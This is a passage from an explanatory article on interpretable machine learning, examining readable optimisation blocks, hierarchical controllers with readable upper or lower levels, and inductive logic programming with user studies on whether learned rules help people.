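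This is a lot to infer from data that describe neighbourhoods and don't record anyone's purchases. The reading also leaves out most of the formula. For each polynomial, the researchers keep the two to five terms with the largest coefficients and put the rest in a residual. Their larger models use 12 variables, and a quadratic polynomial in 12 variables has 90 terms besides the constant, so at least 85 would go into the residual. Many small terms can together outweigh a large one. The researchers also shorten the objective to (1 − *P*)(1 + *P* − *R*), which multiplies out to coefficients of 1, nearly twice the learned ones. Because tanh flattens large values, doubling its input changes the predictions.

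The other two models are stacks of blocks that use weighted sums instead of quadratics. This keeps each formula short but removes products such as rooms times price. A reader learns roughly what each block responds to, but less exactly than with the single block. The recommended reading order is from the bottom up, starting with the blocks that take in the data, then the blocks that combine their outputs, then the block at the top.

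The smaller stack, [2,1], has two blocks at the bottom and one at the top. The researchers call one bottom block an economic-sensitive buyer, who responds mainly to large-lot zoning and the share of lower-income residents. The other is a location-sensitive buyer, who responds mainly to the Charles River and access to highways. With the outputs of the two bottom blocks as *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the λ weights rounded to 1, the top block is

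$$\tanh(0.428b_1 - 0.168b_2 + 0.406) - \max(0,\, -0.551b_1 - 0.356b_2 + 0.219) - |0.147b_1 - 0.178b_2 + 0.421|$$

If both outputs are 1, the value is 0.19. Raising *b*₂ to 2 raises the value to 0.25, despite its negative weight in the objective, because the equality penalty shrinks by more than the objective does. A reader has to work through all three terms just to find the direction of an effect. An "objective" made of other blocks' objectives and penalties also has no units.

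The larger stack, [5,3,1], has three levels.

| Level | The researchers' names for the blocks |
|---|---|
| Bottom | Location-sensitive, risk-sensitive, economic-sensitive, zoning-contrast and affordability-preferring buyers |
| Middle | Integrated location–economic, budget-conflict and balanced trade-off buyers |
| Top | Representative composite buyer |

Ma, Liang and Li cite an economics paper describing a similar preference for each block in the lower two levels. One of these papers, for example, studies how much home buyers value access to railways. They conclude that the model has reconstructed existing scientific knowledge.

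### Names for random numbers

The published weights do not support that conclusion. Some of the names fit the weights badly. The economic-sensitive buyer in the larger stack supposedly cares about school quality, but the dataset's only school variable, the number of pupils per teacher, is not among the model's 12 variables. In the smaller stack, the objective with high weights for zoning and lower-income residents (0.25 and 0.23) has a weight larger in magnitude (−0.28) for highway access, which is supposed to characterise the other buyer.

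The weights also appear to be almost the same as before training. Training starts from random weights, and a common default in neural-network software draws them from between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n* for a formula with *n* inputs. If two models use the same sequence of random numbers, and one has a formula with 2 inputs where the other has a formula with 12, the same draws give the 12-input formula starting weights that are √(2/12), or about 0.41, times those of the 2-input formula.

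The top block of the smaller stack has 2 inputs. The third bottom block of the larger stack, which comes at the same point in the sequence, has 12. The table compares the top block's nine numbers, in the order of the formula above, with the first nine weights in the bottom block's objective.

| Top block of [2,1] | Multiplied by 0.41 | Third bottom block of [5,3,1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.428 | 0.17 | 0.17 (crime) |
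| −0.168 | −0.07 | −0.07 (zoning) |
| 0.406 | 0.17 | 0.16 (industry) |
| −0.551 | −0.22 | −0.22 (river) |
| −0.356 | −0.15 | −0.14 (pollution) |
| 0.219 | 0.09 | 0.08 (rooms) |
| 0.147 | 0.06 | 0.06 (age of houses) |
| −0.178 | −0.07 | −0.07 (distance from jobs) |
| 0.421 | 0.17 | 0.17 (highways) |

One block combines two types of buyer and the other weights features of a neighbourhood, so nothing about Boston would explain why their numbers match. The first two bottom blocks of the two stacks also agree to within about 0.01, and every published λ lies between 0.997 and 1.004. Both models almost certainly started from the same random numbers and hardly changed in training, which would make the buyer types plausible names for random weights.

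The single block seems free of this problem. Its coefficients started close to zero, so values such as −0.56 must come from training. The researchers could have checked the stacks by training each model several times from different random numbers and seeing whether the same buyers appeared each time. None of their experiments involved human readers, so they did not test whether other people would read the blocks the same way without seeing the names.

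### How well the blocks predict

The prediction tests used other models, so the problem with the Boston stacks does not affect them. Ma, Liang and Li compared a single block and a shallow stack with ten other methods on ten standard datasets of 182 to 48,842 records each. The tasks included predicting income, rearrest and faults in steel plates. The two versions came second and third by average rank on a score that weights every class equally. The shallow stack beat a standard neural network, and its results were not significantly different from those of the best method.

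The stacks that predicted well were much larger than those in the housing example. The researchers let the tuning procedure choose between 24 and 40 blocks for the first level. The income dataset has 14 features, so with 24 blocks of three terms each, the first level alone has at least 1,008 weights (24 × 3 × 14). A person could look up any one of these weights but could hardly keep track of what they do together.

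For larger inputs, the model was compared with an energy-based network, which also scores each possible answer but calculates the score with ordinary neural layers. The two kinds of model had similar numbers of parameters. The table shows the percentage of images that each classified correctly, with one, two and three levels.

| Images | Model | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
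| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Blocks | 97.97 | 98.05 | 97.93 |
| | Energy-based network | 98.15 | 98.11 | 98.14 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Blocks | 89.26 | 88.96 | 88.79 |
| | Energy-based network | 88.79 | 88.88 | 89.33 |

On text, the differences were equally small. With one level, the blocks sorted 89.52 per cent of news items correctly against the network's 88.74, and 91.56 per cent of Yelp reviews against 91.16. With two levels, the network was slightly more accurate on news (89.29 per cent to 89.22) and the blocks were slightly more accurate on reviews (91.39 to 91.32). With three levels, the blocks assigned slightly more probability to the correct answers in both text datasets, but their confidence was further from their accuracy. The blocks took longer to train on images, for example 140 seconds against the network's 105 for three levels on the digits.

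The blocks therefore reduce accuracy only slightly here, but they are not readable at this size. The one-level image model has 208,384 parameters, and its inputs are single pixels. For text, the researchers compressed the word counts into 128 unnamed numerical components, so even a short formula that used "component 57" would be hard to interpret.

### When two readings fit equally well

A readable model can still mislead if another set of parameters fits the data just as well and suggests a different explanation. A model is identifiable if the data would fix its parameters uniquely. Ma, Liang and Li offer a variant meant to be identifiable, which replaces the penalty max(0, *C*) with a smooth curve and |*T*| with *T*². They prove that if two models of this type have the same structure and give every option the same utility, their parameters are the same, apart from harmless differences such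 as the sign of *T*. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, the parameters are unique only up to the overall scale of the utility. The housing example uses the ordinary version, which the proof does not cover.

The proof assumes that nobody can reproduce one component of the model by adding up others. This can fail even in a small block. Suppose a driver model has two equality terms, with *p* for the difference from the traffic's speed and *q* for the difference from a two-second gap. Then

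$$2p^2 + 2q^2 = (p+q)^2 + (p-q)^2$$

The left side describes a driver with two separate aims, while on the right each aim concerns a mixture of speed and gap. Both give identical predictions, so no amount of data could show which is correct. Ma, Liang and Li used two equality terms in their single-block experiments, though with absolute values instead of squares. They suggest choosing component formulas that make the assumption more plausible, and removing components with almost no weight after training. They also accept that it is not well understood how their guarantees behave in very large models.

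The variant's predictions also provably approach the true probabilities as the data and the model grow, even if people do not really choose by solving such problems. The model can therefore predict choices well without describing how people make them, just as a model can predict house prices correctly without describing why anyone bought a house.

### Eight linear experts

A second design makes both levels of a robot controller readable. In the system of Emunds and colleagues, written rules choose among neural skills. Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025), in *SMOSE*, make the skills simple as well. Their controller has eight "experts", each of which calculates the robot's movements as weighted sums of its sensor readings, and a router that chooses among them. For sensor readings *s*, the router gives expert *m* a score, and the expert with the highest score sets the action *a*:

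$$m^* = \arg\max_m\,(\Theta s)_m, \qquad a = \theta_{m^*}\, s$$

Here Θ holds the router's weights and θ holds the chosen expert's weights. The router chooses an expert at every time step. Reinforcement learning trains both levels together, with a penalty for sending most of the work to a few experts. A neural network estimates future rewards during training but is not part of the finished controller.

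One of the test tasks is Reacher, in which an arm with two joints has to touch a target. Vincze and colleagues interpret its controller expert by expert, using the largest weights. If $y_T$ is the target's *y* coordinate, and Δx and Δy are the fingertip's coordinates minus the target's, the two relevant scores in the following example are

$$S_2 \approx -3.5y_T + 8.3\Delta y, \qquad S_8 \approx -2.6y_T + 10.3\Delta y$$

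Suppose the target is at (0.1, −0.1) and the fingertip is at (0.05, 0), so Δx is −0.05 and Δy is 0.1. Expert 8 has the highest score of the eight experts, 1.29, and Expert 2 is next with 1.18. Expert 8 therefore sets the forces, turning the first joint with 3.6$x_T$ − 2.2Δx = 0.47 and the second with 4.4Δy = 0.44. Its lead shrinks as the fingertip gets closer to the target's *y* coordinate, and Expert 2 takes over once Δy falls below 0.045.

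Each step takes only simple arithmetic, but a reader has to compare all eight scores, because one score on its own can mislead. Vincze and colleagues take Expert 7's score, −2.5$y_T$ + 6.4Δy, to mean that this expert acts when the target's *y* coordinate is negative and the fingertip's is much larger, but Expert 8 always scores higher in that situation. With the printed weights, one of Experts 1, 2 and 8 outscores Expert 7 wherever the arm and target are. If Expert 7 acts at all, it must be because of the smaller weights that the summary leaves out.

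The published interpretation also has mistakes in two of the eight experts. For Expert 1, the chart of weights shows −7.1 for the target's *x* coordinate, but the equation omits the minus sign and the number. For Expert 2, two signs in the equation are the opposite of those in the chart. One of them affects the explanation, which describes the joints as responding to Δx in opposite ways, although both weights are negative in the chart. If specialists make such mistakes with a few weights per expert, other readers probably will too. Vincze and colleagues did not run a test with readers.

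Even a correct reading of both levels explains only one step. Experts 3 and 4 mostly push the arm away from the target. The suggested reason for Expert 3 is that it builds momentum that other experts use later. To check this, a reader would need to follow many choices in a row and know how the arm moves in between. For the same reason, the experts have numbers instead of names, since most, unlike "change lanes", do not correspond to a task a person would recognise.

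Vincze and colleagues also fit eight small decision trees to the router's choices, one for each expert, to show when that expert should take control. These trees are surrogates and can be wrong about the router, but the risk is smaller than usual because readers can check them against the actual scores.

The controllers did well on most of the six tasks. The table shows average rewards over 1,000 test episodes, from ten training runs. Higher is better, including for negative scores. The results for earlier readable methods are approximate because Vincze and colleagues took them from published graphs. The small network uses about as many parameters per decision as the readable controller, and the large one has around 70,000 or more.

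| Task | SMOSE | Best earlier readable method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,224 | 1,090 | 2,967 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,005 | 3,076 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 2,211 | 4,163 | 5,255 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,310 | 6,389 | 7,214 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −58.5 | −4.8 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 280 | 59 | 69 |

Swimmer is the clear failure. The networks trained with the same algorithm also did badly, and the earlier readable method, which evolves small programs, did far better than all of them, so the training algorithm is a more likely cause than the readable form. The Ant controller is readable only in a limited sense, since it has 3,808 parameters and uses 672 of them in each decision.

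### Readable blocks at critical points

Ma, Liang and Li do not insist on readable blocks everywhere. For future work, they suggest three ways to combine blocks with opaque networks:

- A network could extract features from raw data, and blocks could make the decision from those features.
- Blocks could replace only the high-risk or decision-critical parts of a model.
- Blocks could go where a real process resembles optimisation, such as a buyer weighing price against location.

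The first combination would keep the blocks small, but a person can't interpret a formula whose inputs have no known meaning, which is the same difficulty as with the compressed text. The second is closer to how engineers might build a car, with a readable rule for emergency braking and a network for keeping to the middle of the lane. It relies on knowing in advance which parts are critical. In the pneumonia model, people discovered that the asthma component was critical only after they had read it.

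## What is gained and lost when only one level is readable?

Designers who accept an opaque level can put it below a readable one or above it. Researchers have built both kinds of agent, mostly for video games and simulated robots.

### Written rules above neural skills

The four Seaquest rules discussed earlier belong to NEXUS, the system that Emunds and colleagues built. NEXUS receives a list of objects, such as the submarine, divers and sharks, with their positions, rather than the picture on the screen, so people can write conditions like "an enemy is close". In the experiments, the game supplied this list directly. A car would need another model to find the objects in camera images, and that model would probably be opaque too. Emunds and colleagues simulated an unreliable object detector, which missed objects 10 per cent of the time and got positions wrong by a few pixels. NEXUS's scores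 in Seaquest fell sharply when these errors appeared only in testing, but just slightly when they also appeared in training.

The three skills have short written reward functions. Rescuing earns a reward when the number of divers on board rises, and surfacing earns one when the oxygen refills. Fighting gains a point when the game score goes up and loses one when the submarine loses a life. All three skills learn from the same games, because each reward function can score any move, whichever skill made it.

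People can check these functions before training starts. The language model GPT-4o wrote first versions from the game's manual, and Emunds and colleagues revised all three. GPT-4o's version rewarded fighting whenever the number of enemies fell, which could also happen when an enemy left the screen. The final version may still reward the fighting skill for delivering divers, because that also raises the score. A reader can spot such problems in the code, but the code only shows what training encourages, and the network may learn something else.

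The symbolic version of NEXUS chooses skills by the four rules. In the neural version, a network estimates *Q*(*s*, *n*), the future game reward from running skill *n* in situation *s*, and picks the skill with the highest estimate. The mixed version does the same, but only among the skills that its rules allow:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{n\,:\,c_n(s)=1} Q(s,n)$$

Here $c_n(s)$ is 1 if the rules allow skill *n*. In Seaquest they always allow fighting. They allow rescuing if a diver is available, and surfacing if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board.

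When oxygen is low, an enemy is close and a diver is within reach, the symbolic rules make the submarine surface. The mixed rules allow it to surface, fight or collect the diver, so the network could keep fighting until the oxygen ran out. A reader of the mixed rules learns only what the submarine will not do, such as surface when it has plenty of oxygen and divers still to collect.

The network often has to choose between skills. In the mixed version, the rescuing skill ran in about 20 per cent of all time steps, which was 30 per cent of the steps in which the rules allowed it. The rules must therefore have allowed rescuing in about two-thirds of all steps (0.20 / 0.30), and they also allowed fighting in all of those steps. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the network's choices with random ones, performance dropped considerably.

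The complexity measures give a different impression. They make the mixed version look like the simplest, although its rules settle the least.

| Policy | Rules | Conditions | Checks per decision | What the rules determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 | Single moves |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 | Which skill runs |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Which skills the network may choose |

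One of NUDGE's rules makes the submarine fire left if it is facing left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth. NEXUS leaves all of this to the fighting skill, which the counts don't include. Emunds and colleagues claim only to explain why a skill runs and what its training aimed at, not how it carries out its task.

NUDGE's rules don't fully explain its moves either. The rules for dodging an enemy upwards and downwards have identical conditions. The figure of 23.56 is based on the assumption that the agent checks the rules in order, but an agent that did so would never dodge downwards. Either something outside the rules breaks the tie, or some of the 16 rules are never used.

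### What happens when the enemies disappear

Agents that learn only from the game score tend to shoot enemies in Seaquest and neglect the divers. Emunds and colleagues therefore also measured progress towards the goals in the games' manuals. In Seaquest they counted rescued divers. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to reach her child, they measured how much of the level she completed. They then removed all the threats from both games, which should make the games easier, without retraining the agents.

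The table includes PQN, which is an ordinary neural agent, and BlendRL, which switches between rules for single moves and a neural policy. Percentages above 100 presumably mean the agent continued into the next level.

| Agent | Divers rescued | Divers rescued, no threats | Kangaroo level completed | Kangaroo level completed, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
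| NEXUS, symbolic | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

A person could have predicted from its rules that the symbolic version would improve in Seaquest. Without enemies, the rule for close enemies never applies, so the submarine goes after every available diver until it has to surface.

The same reasoning fails in Kangaroo. The rule for nearby threats stops applying there too, but the symbolic version completed much less of the level than before. Emunds and colleagues describe the drops in Kangaroo as small, but a fall from 84 to 52 per cent seems large. The cause may be in the two remaining skills, climbing and collecting fruit, or in how often each one runs, but people can't tell which from the rules alone.

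NUDGE and BlendRL completed more of the Kangaroo level than any version of NEXUS, with or without threats. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to the detailed conditions that people wrote by hand for those systems. BlendRL's results in Seaquest varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 43 divers in the game without threats. Even so, these results give no reason to think that moving the rules up to the level of skills generally improves performance. The advantage is a shorter set of rules that takes less work to write.

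### Trees above numbered skills

The skills in NEXUS have names because people decided in advance what they should be. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SkillTree*, had a simulated robot arm learn its skills from recordings instead. In one task, the arm had to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light. Training went as follows:

1. Cut the recordings into segments of ten time steps, and have a network turn each segment into a list of numbers *z*.
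2. Compare *z* with the 16 rows of a table, and replace it with the nearest row, $k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert$. Each row is a skill, and *k* is its number.
3. Train a second network to reproduce the recorded movements from the chosen row and the current state of the arm and the objects. This network is the lower level.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a "soft" decision tree that picks a skill every ten steps.
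5. Fit an ordinary decision tree to the soft tree's choices, and let it take over.

At each branching point, the soft tree uses all 60 measurements of the kitchen to calculate a probability of going left, σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A tree with six layers has 63 branching points, which together contain 63 × 61 = 3,843 weights, counting *b*. That is too many for anyone to keep in mind. The ordinary tree tests one measurement at a time. It began as an imitation of the soft tree, but Rudin's objection to surrogates does not apply, because the ordinary tree replaces the soft one and chooses the skills itself.

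The table shows the average number of subtasks completed. The neural agent, SPiRL, also uses skills, but a network chooses them. The plain tree imitates SPiRL.

| Agent | Kitchen, first set | Kitchen, second set | Drawer, slider and lights | Office cleaning | End points in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 1.48 | – |
| SkillTree | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 64 |
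| Plain tree | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 949–998 |

Making the upper level readable does not seem to reduce performance much here, but Wen and colleagues fitted this version of SkillTree only to the more successful attempts. Without that selection, the averages were 3.06, 2.52, 2.42 and 2.00, so SkillTree did worse than SPiRL in two of the four tasks and about equally well in another.

A tree with only seven questions still completed 3.03 subtasks on average in the first kitchen task. A person can follow it easily, but one of its questions is whether the second object measurement is at most −1.29, and its answers are skill numbers. To learn what the numbers meant, Wen and colleagues ran each skill on its own and recorded which subtasks it completed. People therefore learn what a skill tends to achieve by testing it rather than by reading. A skill may also behave differently halfway through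 a task, when the arm and the objects are in other positions. The 2024 preprint acknowledges that the lower level "still lacks explainability" because it is a neural network.

An older solution is to describe skills in ordinary language. Saulières lists four works in which the policies at one level have symbolic labels or descriptions in words, including a 2018 paper by Shu, Xiong and Socher. With a label such as "stack the blue block", an observer would know the robot's current aim without running the skill separately. But, like a written reward function, a label describes only the skill's purpose.

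In Dot-to-Dot, Beyret and colleagues' 2019 method for robot arms, an upper agent generates a series of sub-goals to guide a lower one. If people can recognise what a sub-goal represents, such as a gripper position, they can read the sub-goals passed between the levels even if both levels are opaque.

### Programs below a neural chooser

Programs can be the upper level of an agent or the lower one. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes recent methods in which a program directs learned agents below it. In HIPO, the system Lin, Lee and colleagues present in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (2024), a neural network chooses among skills that are programs.

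HIPO controls Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. A Karel program combines five actions and five tests (such as whether the way ahead is clear) with commands such as "if", "while" and "repeat". A simple program might be "while the way ahead is clear, move; then pick up a marker". Given a grid, a person can work out every move this program would make.

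To find useful programs, Lin and colleagues represent each one as a list of numbers *z*, so that small changes to the numbers give similar behaviour. The search tries 64 variations at a time, averages the best few and repeats from there. Each variation gets the score

$$G(z) = \bar{R}(z)\;\sigma\!\left(-\max_i \cos(z, z_i)\right)$$

where $\bar{R}(z)$ is the average reward when the program runs in random sequences with the programs already chosen, and $\cos(z, z_i)$ measures its similarity to each of them. For an exact copy of an earlier program, the similarity is 1 and the second factor is 0.27. For an unrelated program, the similarity is 0 and the factor is 0.5. A copy therefore has to earn almost twice as much reward to get the same score.

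The search favours programs that differ from one another, but it doesn't give each one a separate purpose. In a task called Inf-DoorKey, Karel opens doors between four rooms by picking up markers in some rooms and putting them down in others. Programs 1 and 5 can pick up markers, programs 3, 4 and 5 can put them down, and program 2 moves between rooms. In one run, Karel got through all four rooms with the sequence 5, 3, 5, 3, 1, 4, 4, 2, 5, 4, 5. A person can check what each program does, but not why program 3 came after program 5, because the network made that choice from the grid and the program that had just finished.

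Lin and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by running the same programs in random order. The best possible score in each task is 1.

| Task | HIPO | Same programs, random order | Neural policy choosing single moves | One program for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seesaw | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Up-N-Down | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Farmer | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
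| Inf-DoorKey | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Inf-Harvester | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

HIPO's programs achieve almost nothing without the network, so people who read only the programs miss much of the reason for its success. The policy in the last column is readable throughout. Another group's method found it by changing a program bit by bit and keeping the improvements. It did best in Inf-Harvester, where Karel has to collect nearly 400 markers, but did much worse than HIPO in the other tasks.

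Lin and colleagues derived a chart from the network to make its choices easier to follow. They reduced each grid to one of a small number of codes and recorded which program followed which code. The chart for Farmer has codes numbered up to O31, with no description of what they mean. The chart also only approximates the network, because reducing the grids to codes loses information. Using fewer codes makes the chart simpler but less able to match the network's performance. Lin and colleagues describe HIPO as "only partially or locally interpretable".

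The number of programs matters too. HIPO uses three or five in each of these tasks, few enough for a person to read them all. One run of *InnateCoder* (2025), a later method that learns program skills with the help of foundation models, used 5,000. A person could read any one of these when the agent used it, but could hardly know them all.

### Rules that finish a network's decision

Mu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, also made the lower level readable. They object that hierarchical agents whose skills are neural networks can't show how a particular action depends on the situation. Their own agent plays text-based cooking games and receives the situation as a graph of facts, each linking two things by a relation, such as "potato – needs – sliced". At each time step, a neural network chooses a type of action,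 such as taking, cutting or cooking, and rules then choose the exact action of that type.

The method gets its rules from the recorded play of a neural agent. For each type of action *k* and each fact *e*, it calculates

$$I_k(e) = f_k(e)\,\log\frac{1}{f(e)}$$

Here $f_k(e)$ is the share of situations with that type of action in which the fact holds, and *f*(*e*) is the share of all situations in which it holds. Suppose a fact holds whenever the agent cuts something, and in 18 per cent of situations overall. Its importance for cutting is then 1 × log(1/0.18) = 1.71. A fact that always holds scores zero, because log 1 is 0. The method keeps the facts that score above a threshold, which left four for cutting. It also replaces names such as "potato" with "object", so that one rule covers all foods.

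| Fact | Importance |
|---|---|
| The player is carrying the object | 1.70 |
| The object needs this kind of cut | 1.67 |
| The object is in the recipe | 1.01 |
| The object is uncut | 0.98 |

To choose an action, the agent counts how many of these facts hold for each possibility. If the player is carrying an uncut potato and the recipe requires it sliced, "slice potato" matches all four facts and "dice potato" matches only three, so the agent slices. Anyone can check this decision by looking at the list. But the rules must pick an action of the type the network chose. If the network chooses cooking when the potato still needs slicing, the rules will pick the best-matching way to cook it, and a reader can't find out why the network chose cooking.

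The readable rules also helped the agent in unfamiliar games. On the easiest of four difficulty levels, Mu and colleagues replaced the rules with a second neural network. Both versions scored 100 out of 100 in the training games, but in new games the version with rules still scored 100 and the version with the second network scored only 70. On the hardest level, the agent with rules scored 65.5 in the training games, while the neural agent it had learned from scored 100. But the agent with rules did better than that neural agent in new games, scoring 49.7.

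### Predicting, repairing and checking

The two patterns allow people to do different things, and the table compares them on four common tasks.

| Task | Readable level above | Readable level below |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next goal | Possible where the rules leave one choice | Not possible, though people can predict how the current program will continue |
| Trace a failure | To a particular rule, or to a skill as a whole | To a particular line of a program, or to the chooser as a whole |
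| Edit a rule | Changes goals and priorities | Changes movements |
| Check a single movement | Not possible | Possible |

Suppose the submarine in Seaquest runs out of oxygen under the symbolic version of NEXUS. If engineers see from the log that the surfacing skill never ran, they can read the rule, find that the threshold for low oxygen is 10, and raise it. If the skill ran in good time and the submarine stayed down, the fault is somewhere in a neural network, and they will have to retrain it. In HIPO, people can read the programs but not the network that chooses between them. If Karel walks past a marker that its current program should pick up, a person can find the faulty line. If the program works but was the wrong one for that room, the explanation is in the network.

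Edits need testing in both patterns. A higher oxygen limit makes the submarine surface more often, which interrupts fights and rescues that the skills would otherwise have finished. An edit to one of HIPO's programs may cause the network that chooses among them to choose badly, because it was trained with the old version. For instance, if an engineer shortens a program so that it clears half a room instead of all of it, the network may still go on to the next room.

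A readable lower level lets people rule out some actions completely, an advantage that the complexity measures don't capture. If none of Karel's programs contains the command for putting down a marker, Karel will never put one down, whatever the network chooses. Similarly, if a car's only skills are readable programs that never command a speed above the limit, even a badly faulty chooser can't make the car command one. Rules above neural skills can't provide this assurance. They can prevent the car from starting to overtake in the rain, but the network that keeps it in its lane might still speed the car up for a reason the rules don't cover.

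Safe individual movements can add up to bad driving. A car might change lanes every few seconds and carry out each change perfectly. Engineers who could read only the lower level would find nothing wrong with any of the lane changes.

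## How can models of relations and groups be made readable?

A driver brakes because the car ahead brakes, and a bird turns because its neighbours turn. A relational model can express this dependence in a single rule, such as "X brakes if X is following Y and Y brakes". The variables X and Y can stand for any two vehicles, so with ten vehicles on the road, the rule covers 90 ordered pairs (10 × 9). Similarly, "a visible enemy" in NUDGE's rules for Seaquest can be any enemy on the screen. Such rules are easy to read, but to check a particular decision, a person also has to find out which individuals matched the rule.

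Graph neural networks are harder to read. They represent individuals as nodes and relations as links, and each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. *GNNExplainer* (2019) describes this as the reason for their success, but it also mixes the influence of different individuals. Suppose car A follows car B, which follows car C. In each round, A and B replace their number with the average of their own and that of the car ahead, while C keeps its number. If the cars start with speeds *a*, *b* and *c*, A's number after two rounds is

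$$\frac{a + 2b + c}{4}$$

Speeds of 100, 100 and 60 give 90, and so do 100, 80 and 100. Nobody could tell from A's number alone whether B or C had slowed down. Real networks pass long lists of numbers through learned functions, which makes the influences much harder to separate.

### Learning a rule from examples

Inductive logic programming avoids this mixing by learning explicit rules. The learner receives background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E*⁺ and negative examples *E*⁻. It searches for a set of rules *H* that, together with *B*, logically implies every positive example and no negative one:

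$$B \cup H \models e \;\text{ for all } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \;\text{ for all } e \in E^-$$

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, used family relations to study such rules. Suppose that the background knowledge contains these facts from their family tree:

- Jake is the father of Alice, who is the mother of Ted, who is the father of Bob.
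- John is the father of Harry, who is the father of Sam.

The learner has to find a relation *p* that holds for Jake and Ted, Alice and Bob, and John and Sam, but not for John and Harry or Jake and Bob. A search could go as follows:

1. "X is the father of Y" implies a negative example, John and Harry, so the learner rejects it.
2. "X is the father of Z, and Z is the father of Y" implies no negative examples, but the only positive one it implies is John and Sam.
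3. A second rule for a mother's father and a third for a father's mother bring in the other two positive examples.

These three rules fit all the data, but they leave out a mother's mother, because no example includes one. The learner can do better by inventing a new relation, *p1*:

$$p1(X,Y) \leftarrow father(X,Y)$$
$$p1(X,Y) \leftarrow mother(X,Y)$$
$$p(X,Y) \leftarrow p1(X,Z),\; p1(Z,Y)$$

The arrow means "if", and the comma means "and". A named property or relation such as *father* is called a predicate, so this step is called predicate invention. A person would call *p1* "parent" and *p* "grandparent", but the learner supplies only the symbols.

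According to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), such systems can learn from a few examples, often just one, and can add the learned rules to their background knowledge. A learner could therefore reuse *p1* to define great-grandparents. Each invention also adds a level, and a reader needs to understand the lower rules to understand the upper ones.

### Do invented predicates help readers?

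Muggleton and colleagues tested this with 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. The students read programs for four family relations and answered seven questions about each, such as whether the relation held between two particular people. Some students saw "father" and "mother" in the programs, while others saw only *q1* and *q2*. For each student, two of the four programs included the invented predicate. The students also had to name each relation, either before or after the questions.

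In the table, length is the number of times that predicates and variables occur in a program.

| Relation | Length without *p1* | Length with *p1* | Students who named it correctly | Average score with correct name | Average score with wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
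| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Familiar names made the programs easier to understand, but the invented predicate did not help in general. It seemed to help only with great-grandparents, where it shortens the program by three-quarters, and only among students who saw *q1* and *q2* and named the relation after answering the questions. These students answered about 1.6 more questions correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

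"Ancestor" was the hardest, although its program is short. The program refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is an ancestor of Y. Counting rules or conditions would make this program look simple.

Students who named a relation correctly also scored higher, but this doesn't show that the name helped them. Naming the relation before the questions did not raise scores, and people who can already answer the questions may find the name more easily.

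### Can a learned rule teach people something?

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches its result to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this last standard makes it possible to test by experiment whether an explanation helps people.

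Muggleton and colleagues ran an experiment with 43 students. They disguised the grandparent relation as a rule about fictitious chemicals, so that nobody could rely on knowledge of families. They asked 22 of the students to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen tried to write it down, and one succeeded. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after reading the rules that a program called Metagol had learned.

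The remaining students saw the rules without first trying to find them, and scored 4.33. This was not significantly different from 5.24, so practice with the examples probably does not account for most of the improvement. But the first score may make the improvement look larger than it was. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, and guessing on those alone would give an average of 2.5. Many students presumably left questions unanswered until they had seen a rule. The students also knew Prolog, so the result may not apply to people who can't read logic programs.

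Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players occupy territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but people are less likely to recognise them. In three earlier trials with the ordinary game, many participants already played well, and explanations had no consistent effect.

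The learner found one rule for each number of moves needed to win. It uses the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

- One move: make a move that wins.
- Two moves: make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- Three moves: get exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it and leaves you a position that you can win in two moves.

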